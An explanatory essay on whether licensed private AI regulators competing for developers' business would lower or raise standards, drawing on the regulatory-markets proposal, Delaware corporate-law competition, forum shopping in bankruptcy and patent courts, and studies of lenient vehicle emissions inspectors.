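# Whether competing private AI regulators race to the bottom or to the top

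## Licensed private AI regulators and the dispute about their competition

Governments usually regulate an industry through a public agency that writes and enforces the rules. Several recent proposals for artificial intelligence (AI) would give most of that work to government-licensed private organizations. Each private regulator would set detailed requirements for AI developers and check that they meet them. A public licensing authority would grant the licences, supervise the regulators and withdraw licences from those that perform badly. Often several regulators would hold licences at once, and each developer would choose one and pay its fees.

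A government considering such a scheme has to predict which regulator developers will choose. If they choose the most lenient, that regulator gains clients, its rivals relax their requirements to keep up, and standards fall in a race to the bottom. If they instead choose regulators for rigor or effectiveness, perhaps because customers and insurers trust a demanding regulator's approval more, regulators compete by doing the job better, and standards rise in a race to the top. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme in 2026 under which the state may approve up to five "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the usual American name for such bodies.

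### How a regulatory market works

Much of this debate stems from "regulatory markets", a proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is the kind of company the scheme would regulate. Clark and Hadfield (2020) first applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint that had circulated since December 2019. The current version of the proposal is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), published in the Winter 2026 issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics*.

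Hadfield and Clark start from two shortcomings in existing regulation. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements as fast as AI changes. Industry bodies that write technical standards know more, but voters cannot hold them to account, and many of the questions they settle are about values. Hadfield and Clark cite a 2021 report on bias in AI from the International Organization for Standardization, which offers statistical measures for discrimination. Regulators, judges and juries otherwise decide what counts as discrimination using legal concepts and the facts of a case. Under a regulatory market, government would choose the goals and competing private firms would work out how to reach them.

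Government first sets an outcome target, a result that a private regulator must show its clients achieve, and leaves the method open. The target may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable effect on protected groups. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests a target for biological weapons: an AI model must not make it more likely that a non-state actor develops one than existing non-AI tools already do. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes IVO legislation in American states, proposes that the authority base its targets on public feedback.

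Private regulators, commercial or nonprofit, then apply for licences, and each must show that its methods will get its clients to meet the target. It may use written rules, inspections and penalties, but Hadfield and Clark mainly hope for new technology. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might require live data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of a crash.

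The law also requires every developer in the field to sign a contract with one of the licensed regulators. The regulator gets its power over the developer from that contract and from government permission to impose requirements and collect fines. A developer may later switch regulators. Hadfield writes that a developer in good standing with its chosen regulator is also in good standing with the government.

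The authority then monitors results. It could compare the crash rates of cars under different regulators, or check random samples of transactions for money laundering at the banks one regulator oversees. It could also stage attacks on systems that a regulator has approved. If a regulator's clients miss the target, the authority can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark give a detailed example involving red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Government would announce a date by which developers of the most advanced models must hire a licensed red-teaming firm. An expert group would judge licence applicants against a general principle: their testing must justify high confidence that a model cannot be made to help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The group would review licence holders often at first,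 and those reviews would lead to more specific requirements or numerical thresholds.

Private regulation under public supervision already exists in the United States. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules. FINRA has no competitor, but Hadfield wants several AI regulators because nobody yet has reliable methods for testing and controlling advanced AI, and a market would draw money and engineers into inventing them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) made the same case for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, on the grounds that it would turn independent verification into a field of its own.

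### What the licence is supposed to fix

Hadfield and Clark answer the fear of leniency by claiming that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency and do not compete "on the quality of their regulatory services". By quality they mean how far a regulator achieves the public's goals. Every regulator has to meet the government's target to get and keep a licence, so any regulator a client chooses should provide adequate protection. Regulators differ in the fees they charge and in the staff time and delays they impose on the client.

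A market that worked as designed would deliver the protection government asked for at a falling price, which is a more modest outcome than a race to the top. The target is a minimum, and the licence doesn't reward a regulator for the added cost of exceeding it. Protection would rise further if government used the savings to justify a tougher target, or if something other than the licence rewarded rigor. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026), which is critical of the idea, mentions two such rewards in schemes that developers may join voluntarily: a better reputation and, in some versions, protection from lawsuits. But both come from holding a certificate, so they favor a strict regulator over a lenient one only if buyers or courts can tell the two apart.

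The claim also depends on the authority being able to measure protection and actually doing so, and on regulators believing that it will revoke a licence over a bad result. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn of regulators that "skimp on performance to win the business of targets", meaning the regulated companies. A regulator can win business that way only if licensing has failed to hold quality at the required level.

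A little arithmetic shows how these conditions interact. Let *G* be the profit a regulator gains by quietly delivering less than the target, and *L* the value of its licence. Let *a* be the chance that the authority examines the regulator, *m* the chance that an examination reveals the shortfall, and *r* the chance that the authority then revokes the licence. For a regulator that cares only about profit, skimping pays when

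*G* > *a* × *m* × *r* × *L*.

Suppose the authority examines half the regulators, detects half the shortfalls among those it examines, and revokes the licence in two out of five of the cases it detects. A regulator that falls short then has a one in ten chance of losing its licence, so the licence must be worth more than ten times the gain from falling short for honesty to be more profitable. None of these figures describes a scandalously weak authority, but moderate weaknesses at each stage combine to make revocation unlikely. Professional pride, lawsuits and lesser penalties would all strengthen the incentive to be honest.

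Regulators' performance is easiest to measure where harm is common. Cars crash often enough for an authority to compare one regulator's clients with another's. With biological weapons, the hope is that nothing happens at all, so a year without an incident is almost no evidence that a regulator tested well. The authority would have to judge the tests themselves. Hadfield describes current red-teaming methods as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting, and in the worked example the expert group has to decide what "high confidence" means. Hadfield's general reply is that governments can evaluate performance without knowing which technology produces it. This is persuasive for crash rates but much less so for rare catastrophes, because judging those tests takes much of the expertise that governments lack, and that lack was the reason for licensing private regulators.

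Whether the government authority checks on private regulators depends on its funding and its will to do so. Hadfield and Clark say the authority might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and that regulators have a motive to report rivals who cheat, though they concede that regulators might also collude. They also cite two failures of oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was inadequate. Hadfield accepts that the integrity of the whole model depends on government's capacity to regulate the regulators.

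The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence is believable only if the authority would be willing to carry it out. It would hesitate to revoke the only licence, because every developer would then lack the oversight that the law demands. If several regulators hold licences and clients can switch easily, the clients can move to another regulator, and the offender's market share, in Hadfield's phrase, "drops to zero". However, there are few leading AI developers, and Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies cannot easily sustain a competitive market of regulators, each of which needs several clients. They suggest caps on market share, and they expect regulators to gain scale by working in many countries. If there are still too few regulators, both competition and the threat of revocation weaken.

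### The case for expecting a race to the bottom

A demanding regulator takes up a developer's staff time, delays releases and sometimes leads the developer to abandon a product, while much of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Because approval from any licensed regulator satisfies the law equally well, developers have a reason to prefer the least demanding one. Developers also choose and pay their regulators, which gives the regulators a reason to be less demanding. The pessimistic prediction could therefore come true without bribery or rule-breaking.

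Targets for AI leave private regulators room to lower their standards, because words such as "high confidence" need interpretation. The regulator with the most lenient reading attracts clients. A stricter one loses the income that paid for its testing, and then either relaxes its reading or shrinks. The authority learns what adequate testing looks like partly from these regulators, so its standards may drift with theirs. Protection then settles at the lowest level that regulators can offer without the authority detecting and punishing it, even though the target in the statute stays the same.

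Stout makes the institutional part of this argument, observing that verifiers, like credit-rating agencies before them, can face a conflict between maintaining a relationship and enforcing a standard. Stout adds that a verifier needs a licence, access to proprietary systems and the power to withdraw certificates. A scheme with these features reorganizes state oversight rather than replacing it.

Hadfield and Clark would agree with much of this, since they too say that the market works only if governments are willing to regulate the private regulators. Tech Policy Press published a similar warning that AI audits could suffer a race to the bottom in quality unless clear regulations govern them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a theoretical model in which regulators choose low quality, because high quality costs more, unless government intervenes. The two camps differ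 mainly over how much supervision is needed to maintain standards and how likely governments are to keep supplying it.

People often confuse the race to the bottom with forum shopping and regulatory capture. Forum shopping happens when clients choose the court, regulator or certifier they expect to give the most favorable decision. It leads to a race to the bottom only when regulators lower their standards in response. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, and it can happen without competition. Public agencies with a monopoly are exposed to it through lobbying, staff who move between government and industry, and dependence on the industry for information.

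Hadfield defends the proposal by arguing that capture is "probably not higher" among private regulators than public ones, and may well be lower. Hadfield's reasons are that fees can pay for expertise that public budgets do not, and that a captured regulator risks losing its whole business. The comparison is a judgment rather than a measured result. The argument also depends on the threat of license revocation, because without it the fees give regulators a reason to favor the clients who pay them.

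### Cheaper, weaker or merely different

A developer might leave one regulator for another that charges half as much and clears a new model in two weeks instead of six. The new regulator may have automated tests that the old one ran by hand, and catch just as many faults. It would then provide equal protection at lower cost, which is the main purpose of a regulatory market. Or it may have dropped the slow tests, which would leave the public with less protection and, if rivals followed, start a race to the bottom.

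The new regulator may instead use a method that is hard to rank against the old one's. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, all responsible for ensuring that it works comparably well across demographic groups. Three audit the data used to train the system, three run statistical tests on the system in operation, and one convenes jury-like panels of people to judge test cases. One country licenses all seven, another excludes the panels because it has no confidence in them, and a third rejects the audits of training data. An audit of training data might miss a fault that appears only in use, and a statistical test might miss an unfairness that a panel would recognize. Which regulator is strictest depends on which failures matter most, and under the proposal each government decides that.

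Critics will suspect that the developer moved for leniency, while supporters will see efficiency. The fee and speed are consistent with both explanations, as is a high pass rate, which can result from lax tests or well-prepared clients. To distinguish leniency from efficiency, the authority has to measure the same harm among both regulators' clients and account for the possibility that the firms that moved were already safer or riskier. Where the harm is too rare to count, the authority can give both regulators a system with a known fault and see which of them finds it.

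## Finding whose interests drive the choice of regulator

Whether a developer picks a private regulator for leniency or for efficiency depends on which consequences of the choice fall on the people making it. A designer of the regulatory system therefore needs to know who chooses, who is harmed when the regulator is lax, and whether those people can make the choosers bear the losses. The same questions arise when banks choose between supervisors and bond issuers choose between rating agencies, but scholars have argued longest about American companies, which choose the state whose law governs them.

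A company can incorporate in any American state, whether or not it does business there. That state's law then governs the company's internal affairs, mainly the dealings between its directors, managers and shareholders. For example, it determines when shareholders may sue a director and how a board may resist a takeover. About half of the country's public companies are incorporated in Delaware and pay the state an annual franchise tax. To reincorporate in another state, a public company normally needs a recommendation from its board and the votes of a majority of its shares.

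### Managers choose and shareholders bear the cost

William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, started the modern debate with *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). Cary argued that managers decide where a company incorporates and that states want the tax revenue, so states offer law that suits managers at shareholders' expense. On this view, Delaware led the market because its law favored managers most. Cary wanted Congress to set national minimum standards.

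Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that Cary had overlooked share prices. If Delaware law let managers enrich themselves, Delaware companies would earn less for their shareholders, so investors would pay less for the stock and the companies would find it harder to raise money. A low share price would also attract a buyer who could take over the company and dismiss its managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose good law. Most shareholders would not need to read the statute, as long as enough professional investors did.

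The disagreement comes down to how much of the shareholders' loss gets back to the managers. Suppose a lax rule is worth *b* to the managers and lowers the company's value by *v*. The managers bear a share *s* of that fall through their own stock, their bonuses and the risk of losing their jobs. They gain from the lax rule when

*b* > *s* × *v*.

If a rule costs the company $100 million and the managers bear 2% of the loss, they will want the rule whenever it is worth more than $2 million to them. If they bear half the loss, it has to be worth more than $50 million. Winter thought that takeovers and capital markets made the managers' share of the loss, *s*, large, while Cary's argument works only if *s* is small.

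Lucian Bebchuk argued in *Federalism and the Corporation* (1992) that competition may work well for much of company law, where managers have little to gain from a bad rule, but fails where a rule shifts a lot of value from shareholders to managers. Takeover law is the main example. A rule that blocks takeovers protects managers' jobs and removes the threat that was supposed to keep them honest, so it raises *b* and lowers *s*. Bebchuk added that competition also fails where a rule harms people outside the company, because managers and shareholders may both prefer that rule.

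The two camps are closer than they sound. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, points out that Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, prominent believers in a race to the top, agreed with Bebchuk that managers regularly adopt takeover defenses that lower a company's value. Kahan emphasizes when the choice is made. Before a company first sells shares to the public, its owners bear most of the cost of a bad choice, because buyers who dislike the governing law will offer less. Once the company is public, its hired managers may own very little of it, and they can often block a move that would help shareholders by never proposing it.

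A harmful move is harder to push through, because shareholders vote on it. Mutual funds and pension funds now hold much of the stock, and they can pay specialists to advise them on such votes. Eldar and Magnolfi's *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (2025) found that companies with more institutional shareholders were much more likely to choose Delaware when they went public. In their model, this happens because institutions demand shareholder protection, and Delaware's market share grew between 1980 and 2010 because of institutional ownership and acquisitions. This is some of the better evidence for Winter's side, but it depends on the injured group being organized, well informed and able to withhold its money.

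### Testing whether Delaware law makes companies more valuable

In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano of Yale examined how share prices reacted when companies changed their state of incorporation. Other researchers repeated the study, and Kahan puts the usual gain at about 1%. Romano later called the combined findings "compelling evidence that competition benefits investors".

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, doubted that the law had caused the gain. Companies often move when something else about them is changing. A board can schedule the vote for a good period, and a move may make investors expect a takeover offer. Kahan adds that these studies cover only moves that shareholders approved, so they miss companies whose managers stayed because the existing law suited them.

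Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared Delaware companies with similar companies elsewhere using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. From 1981 to 1996, Delaware companies were worth about 5% more, after Daines adjusted for size, industry, profitability, investment opportunities, managers' shareholdings and other factors. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, as one would expect if the state's law left managers exposed to the market.

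The Delaware advantage averaged 5% but varied widely from year to year. In Daines's yearly results, it fell from 12% in 1986 to 5% in 1987 and rose from 4% in 1991 to 12% in 1992. Delaware's law did not change nearly enough to explain this. Bebchuk and colleagues suspected that Daines had measured a difference in the type of company that chooses Delaware, since investors' enthusiasm for different types of company varies from year to year.

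They also asked why so many companies would pass up an easy 5% gain. Those companies must have differed from the ones that took it, and that difference might explain the gap in value. Bebchuk and Cohen had tried to predict which companies were in Delaware from the kinds of characteristics that Daines controlled for, and could account for only 13% of the variation. Much of the rest could come from unmeasured differences, such as more ambitious managers or better lawyers.

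Guhan Subramanian then redid the analysis with refined methods and data from later years. In a first draft, Subramanian (2002) found that Delaware companies were worth 2–3% more from 1991 to 1996 and not significantly more afterwards. The published version, *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004), found the advantage only among small companies, and only in those early years. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian concluded that the pattern cannot support the race-to-the-top view and may support the race-to-the-bottom view.

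Later work has mostly found that incorporating in Delaware has little or no effect on a company's value. Kahan describes a study by Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns of mergers between companies from different states, in which one company's assets in effect move to the other's state. Investors reacted no differently when assets moved into Delaware than when they moved out. Fox (2020), in *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?*, concluded that either Delaware adds little or nothing to the value of companies with a controlling shareholder, or weaker companies of this kind disproportionately choose it. Rhee (2023), in *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law*, goes further and denies that there was ever a race for quality in either direction.

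Even a solid Delaware advantage would not have settled the argument. Bebchuk and colleagues explain that Delaware could be the best of the fifty states even if competition made the law of all fifty worse. Its well-developed legal system would help shareholders in any case, and every state that wanted companies would still have to please managers. The relevant comparison is with the law that would exist without competition, which nobody can observe. The same problem applies to evaluating private AI regulators. Even if one regulator does better than another, competition may have pulled both below the standard a single regulator would have set.

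Bebchuk and colleagues proposed studying the companies' choices directly. They report that states with more antitakeover statutes kept more of their local companies and attracted more from elsewhere. California had no such statutes and did poorly. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme ones that lowered share prices, but this did not hurt them in competing for incorporations.

Kahan cites contrary results. An earlier study by Eldar and Magnolfi found public companies less likely to incorporate in states with strong antitakeover provisions. In Kahan's own research on companies going public, the quality of a state's judges and the flexibility of its law mattered, but antitakeover statutes had no significant effect once the analysis included both. Kahan also doubts that the statutes should matter much, because companies can protect themselves with a poison pill, which makes a hostile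 takeover prohibitively expensive.

Some choices may reflect the habits of advisers more than the wishes of managers or shareholders. In another study Kahan discusses, Anderson found that a young company's law firm was among the strongest influences on where it incorporated. Sophisticated national firms tended to recommend Delaware, and single-state firms their own state. Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found that start-ups leaned toward the law their investors already knew. AI developers will take advice too, and a lawyer who has dealt with one private regulator may well recommend it to the next client. Such habits would slow a race in either direction and favor whichever regulator grew large first.

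### What a regulator earns from each client

A race also requires competitors, and Kahan and Kamar (2002), in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, argued that Delaware had none. They calculated the annual tax each state would collect from a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets that incorporated in the state but did no business there. Delaware would collect $150,000, Georgia $5,000, and every other state less than $1,000. Even if Georgia won a fifth of all public companies, it would gain less than $9 million a year.

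Nevada, widely regarded as Delaware's main rival, then had about 200 public companies with headquarters in other states, which together paid $17,000 a year in $85 report fees. States had also made little effort to attract companies, and none had built an equivalent of Delaware's Court of Chancery, whose judges specialize in company disputes. Kahan and Kamar attribute this partly to politics. A new business court, for example, could require a constitutional amendment and would face opposition from lawyers who wanted to keep jury trials.

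Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that only Delaware was really competing, but thought other states had given up because Delaware would copy any improvement they made. Romano maintained that several states were trying. Nevada's later conduct suggests that incentives can change quickly. Nevada raised its maximum annual tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, and by Kahan's account it now attracts 6–7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state. In research Kahan cites, Michal Barzuza describes Nevada as serving companies that want extremely lax law.

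Lax law does not necessarily harm the shareholders of every company that chooses it. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar 2017) found no convincing evidence that incorporating in Nevada lowers share prices, even though a 2001 reform there exempted directors and officers from much of their liability. An earlier study found that Nevada companies were worth more than others, including Delaware companies. Some companies may gain more from avoiding lawsuits than they lose through weaker discipline. Selection could again explain the result, since investors who dislike lax law can avoid those companies and leave the shares to people who don't mind.

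Private AI regulators would have stronger reasons to compete than most states have had. A state has other revenue and many other purposes, but a private regulator has to win clients to stay in business. A regulator with five clients could lose a fifth of its income if one left. The weak competition that Kahan and Kamar found among states is therefore little reason to expect weak competition among private regulators. Delaware, which relies on income from companies, is a closer comparison.

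### Delaware's response to the threat of departures

In early 2024 the Court of Chancery struck down a $56 billion pay package Tesla had awarded Elon Musk. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* (2026) links the ruling to the attention the business press has since given "DExit", the departure of companies from Delaware to other states.

Delaware's legislature responded to several contested Chancery rulings with Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), enacted in March 2025. The law covers deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, who may be able to influence both sides. If a deal meets the law's conditions, a "safe harbor" protects the controller and the directors from damages and from court orders against the deal. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to seek approval from an informed committee of disinterested directors, from disinterested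 minority shareholders, or from both. Either approval is enough for most such deals, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments* (Neff, Gerber and colleagues, 2026).

Delaware was open about its motive. According to Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the statute for the state, officials and business supporters stressed Delaware's position as the leading home for companies and the franchise revenue that came with it.

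Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, he argued that the law unlawfully limited the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026, so it still applies to earlier deals, except those already in litigation by February 17, 2025. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues, 2026) groups the decision with the court's recent Tesla and Moelis rulings as steps that protect Delaware's pro-business reputation.

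Companies have continued to leave Delaware. In June 2026 Dell's shareholders voted overwhelmingly to move the company's legal home to Texas, as Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Dell leaves Delaware, returns home to Texas*. Because Michael Dell, the founder, holds much of the voting power, the vote is weaker evidence of what outside shareholders want. The appeal of Texas may depend on who governs it. A Bloomberg column in Newsday, *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), predicts that the Democratic victory there in November will weaken technology leaders who want insiders to control corporate decisions.

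SB 21 fits Kahan's account of what different managers want. Hired managers mostly value protection from takeovers. Managers who are also large shareholders fear takeovers less and gain more from rules that make it hard to sue them over deals with their own company. They can often decide whether a company stays or moves, and Delaware gave them more protection from lawsuits. That resembles a race to the bottom, although a clear list of approval steps may also spare companies wasteful litigation. It is not yet clear from share prices which effect is larger.

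The legislature acted out of fear that companies might leave, before any mass departure. A private AI regulator may likewise relax its requirements to keep a client from leaving, so a licensing authority that counts how often developers switch regulators could miss a decline in standards. Developers may rarely switch because they are satisfied or because their regulators give way early.

### Courts that one side chooses

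Some judges have competed for cases even though courts don't depend on fees from the parties. American bankruptcy law often lets large companies choose among courts, and in the 1990s many filed in Delaware. Lynn LoPucki and Sara Kalin called the result a race to the bottom in *The Failure of Public Company Bankruptcies in Delaware and New York* (2001). Their main evidence was that companies reorganized in Delaware and New York returned to bankruptcy more often than those reorganized elsewhere. The managers and lawyers who picked the court got a quick and predictable case, while creditors and employees bore much of the loss if the company failed again.

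Robert Rasmussen and Randall Thomas replied that a second bankruptcy does not by itself prove that the first court did badly. A fast reorganization saves money, and those savings could outweigh the cost of some repeat filings. Companies that chose Delaware may also have differed from those that filed elsewhere. Unlike the share price, the refiling rate records actual failures, but it leaves out the savings from a faster reorganization.

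In *Timing Matters* (2000), Rasmussen and Thomas had already proposed, as a remedy, that a company commit to a bankruptcy court in its charter, long before it got into trouble. Lenders would then know the court when they set their interest rates, and a company that picked a bad court would pay more to borrow. The proposal follows the same logic as Winter's reply to Cary. It works for banks and bondholders, who negotiate terms, but does little for someone injured by the company's product, who never chose to become its creditor.

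Patent litigation gives the choice of court entirely to the plaintiff. Daniel Klerman and Greg Reilly's *Forum Selling* (2016) describes how the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas became a favorite of patent holders, who could often sue a national company in almost any district. Some judges in East Texas wanted more patent cases, for reasons such as prestige and the business that trials brought to their towns. They favored plaintiffs in how they handled requests for transfer, the exchange of evidence and requests to end a case before trial. The accused company could not respond by choosing a different court.

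Klerman and Reilly stress that a few judges willing to behave this way can attract a large share of the country's cases, because plaintiffs can all go to the same place. Similarly, if a licensing authority approves five private regulators and four are conscientious, many developers could still choose the fifth unless something limits how many it can take on. In 2017 the Supreme Court narrowed plaintiffs' choice of court in *TC Heartland v. Kraft Foods*, which confined most patent suits against American companies to districts where the defendant is incorporated or has an established place of business.

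Competition between courts can also reward quality. Dammann (2017), in *Business Courts and Firm Performance*, studied states that created specialized courts for company disputes. Dammann compared companies that gained access to such a court with companies that did not, and found that a new court was associated with a 5–7% rise in Tobin's Q, a measure of company value. This design controls better for fixed differences between companies than Daines's comparison does, though something else may have changed in those states at the same time. Both sides of a company dispute have a stake in the company's value, so a competent court can benefit everyone who might choose it. A patent plaintiff, by contrast, gains from a court that is biased against the defendant.

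### Harm to people with no part in the choice

Shareholders can protect themselves from bad company law by paying less for the company's shares. They can do this badly or late, and evidence from Delaware suggests that this protection is weak where managers have most to gain. Still, shareholders chose to invest in the company and can sell their shares. If criminals use an AI model to copy someone's voice and defraud their family, the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, so they would have no shares to sell or subscription to cancel.

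The earlier inequality shows how much this matters. Let *g* be what a developer saves by choosing a lenient private regulator, *h* the additional harm that society should expect as a result, and *s* the share of that harm that comes back to the developer. The developer makes a choice that is profitable for itself and bad for society when

*s* × *h* < *g* < *h*.

Suppose a more lenient regulator saves the developer $20 million and adds $100 million of expected harm. If the developer bears a tenth of that harm, or $10 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, it still comes out $10 million ahead, while society as a whole loses $80 million. The developer would prefer the stricter regulator only if it had to bear more than a fifth of the harm.

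Better-informed shareholders would not correct this, because they share in the developer's $10 million gain. An efficient stock market would reward managers for choosing the lenient regulator. A study like Daines's would then find that the regulator's clients were worth more, and readers could mistake that for a race to the top. Share prices can show whether company law serves the investors it is meant to protect, but not whether an AI regulator protects people with no stake in the developer.

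The debate over pollution raises a similar problem. Kahan and Kamar list many fields that have borrowed from the Delaware controversy, and environmental scholars drew opposite lessons from it. Richard Revesz argued that states competing for industry would not race to the bottom on environmental rules, even if they did in company law. Daniel Esty expected competition to work less well in environmental regulation than in company law. Voters breathe some of the pollution their state government permits and can vote against that government, but they have less reason to object when the smoke drifts into another state. A private regulator has no voters, so any pressure to protect outsiders has to come from its licence, the courts, its clients' customers or the conscience of its staff.

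A lawsuit can turn a stranger's injury into a cost for the developer, and an insurer that covers such suits can charge the developer for that risk in advance through its premiums. But the victim must identify the developer and prove that its model caused the harm. Lawsuits also become less effective as the harm grows. A company with $5 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of the damage from a $50 billion disaster, however clear its fault. For the rare catastrophes that most worry advocates of AI regulation, *s* is therefore likely to be small even under strict liability law.

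Some voluntary schemes offer certified developers protection from lawsuits, which would reduce *s* further. This protection makes the choice of certifier more valuable to the developer and removes one of the few ways a victim could make that choice expensive. SB 21 at least makes its protection conditional on approval by people who are supposed to be independent of the controlling shareholder, and investors who distrust the arrangement can pay less for the shares, but a stranger harmed by a certified AI system has neither safeguard.

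A designer can apply this reasoning to each type of harm separately. A hospital that buys diagnostic software suffers if the software fails, knows who sold it, and can demand evidence of rigorous testing before it signs. The developer's choice of regulator may therefore protect fairly well against that harm. If the same developer also sells a general model that could help someone make a toxin, the hospital's demands don't protect the people who might be poisoned. How strictly the regulator guards against that harm depends on the outcome target and on the licensing authority's willingness to enforce it.

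## Estimating whether a strict regulator wins or loses clients

The hospital's demand for evidence gives a developer a reason to choose a strict private regulator. But a strict regulator costs more to satisfy and takes longer to approve a model. A designer can estimate which effect is larger by putting a monetary value on each difference between a strict and a lenient regulator.

Let *V* be the profit a developer makes on extra sales because buyers believe the strict regulator's certificate, and *I* what it saves on insurance and liability. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes the lenient regulator as unreliable, and *R* the loss this would cause the regulator's client. Against these stand *C*, the extra cost of meeting the strict regulator's requirements, and *D*, the cost of the extra delay. The developer prefers the strict regulator when

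*V* + *I* + *q* × *R* > *C* + *D*.

Suppose *V* is 15, *I* is 10, *C* is 20 and *R* is 400, all invented figures in millions of dollars. The strict regulator takes four weeks longer to approve a model that would earn 15 a week, so *D* is 60. Choosing the strict regulator then brings in 25 and costs 80. Fear of exposure must outweigh the remaining 55, so *q* must exceed 55 ÷ 400, or 13.75%. If buyers cannot tell strict certificates from lenient ones, *V* is zero, the gap grows to 70, and *q* must exceed 17.5%.

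| Change to the invented figures | Strictness pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 13.75% |
| Buyers cannot tell certificates apart (*V* = 0) | 17.5% |
| Buyers, insurers and courts cannot tell them apart (*V* = 0, *I* = 0) | 20% |
| The extra delay halves (*D* = 30) | 6.25% |
| The developer can lose only half as much (*R* = 200) | 27.5% |

In this example, the strict regulator would gain more by halving its delay than by doubling the value of its certificate, which would lower the threshold only to 10%. Faster testing makes a strict regulator more attractive to clients without any help from buyers or government, provided the speed comes from better tools and not from skipped tests. The start-up in the last row has few assets to lose, so the same risk of exposure deters it less.

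The inequality has no term for harm to outsiders. That harm affects the result only through the law, which can raise *I* and *R* by making the developer liable or requiring it to carry insurance. A licensing authority can also raise *q* by checking regulators' work.

Developers would reach different answers. A company that sells mostly to hospitals might have a *V* of 80 and choose the strict regulator even if nobody exposed the lenient one. A company with a free chatbot might have a *V* of zero. Strict and lenient regulators could then both survive by serving different kinds of developers, and the developers that most need scrutiny could choose the lenient regulators.

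### Car owners reward lenient inspectors

Vehicle emissions testing is close to the worst case for a strict inspector. Many American states license private garages, service stations and dealers to test cars, and owners choose which one to use. If a car fails, the owner has to get it repaired and bring it back. A pass from a strict inspector is worth no more to the owner than a pass from a lenient one, so *V* is zero. Most of the pollution from a car that should have failed harms other people.

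*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) measured how vehicle owners respond to passing or failing an inspection. It used data on 7,519 vehicles that 29 firms in Fresno, California, inspected in late 1992, and matched 2,704 of them to their inspections two years earlier. Among owners who used one of the 29 firms both times, the estimated chance of returning to the same firm was 70% after a pass and 54% after a failure.

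Car owners also tended to avoid firms that failed many cars, even if those firms had never failed theirs. The state did not publish firms' failure rates, so owners probably heard about them from other drivers. Hubbard estimated that an independent garage that failed 24% of cars instead of 16% would lose about half its inspection business. For the average firm, one extra failure a month reduced monthly inspection revenue by $97.69 and profit by $46.71.

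Owners who switched garages after a failure went to much the same firms as owners who switched after a pass, which suggests that they weren't just looking for a garage better suited to a car in bad shape. Hubbard attributes the strong incentive to the ease of switching and to owners' belief that garages differ greatly in how helpful they are.

Hubbard's earlier research found that private inspectors failed about 20% of cars, compared with about 40% in tests that state officials ran outside the normal program. The one exception was newer cars at dealerships, which dealers failed as often as the officials did. A warranty covered emissions repairs on those cars, so their owners did not pay the cost of strictness, *C* in the inequality.

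Hubbard's results show that customers reward leniency, but not that more competition produces more of it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether it does, using 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not attract customers by charging less. They wanted customers mainly for repairs and servicing. This work cost the owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, over $2,200 a year, and garages typically kept half of that as gross margin.

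The researchers counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. They adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and neighborhood of the test. Each additional rival was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Only 7% of cars failed, so this rise meant that roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

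Stations with nearby rivals might differ from isolated ones in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues looked for cases where competition should have had no effect. In their data, 442 stations tested only fleets owned by organizations such as city governments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and nearby rivals did not make them more lenient. Rivals also made no difference to the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

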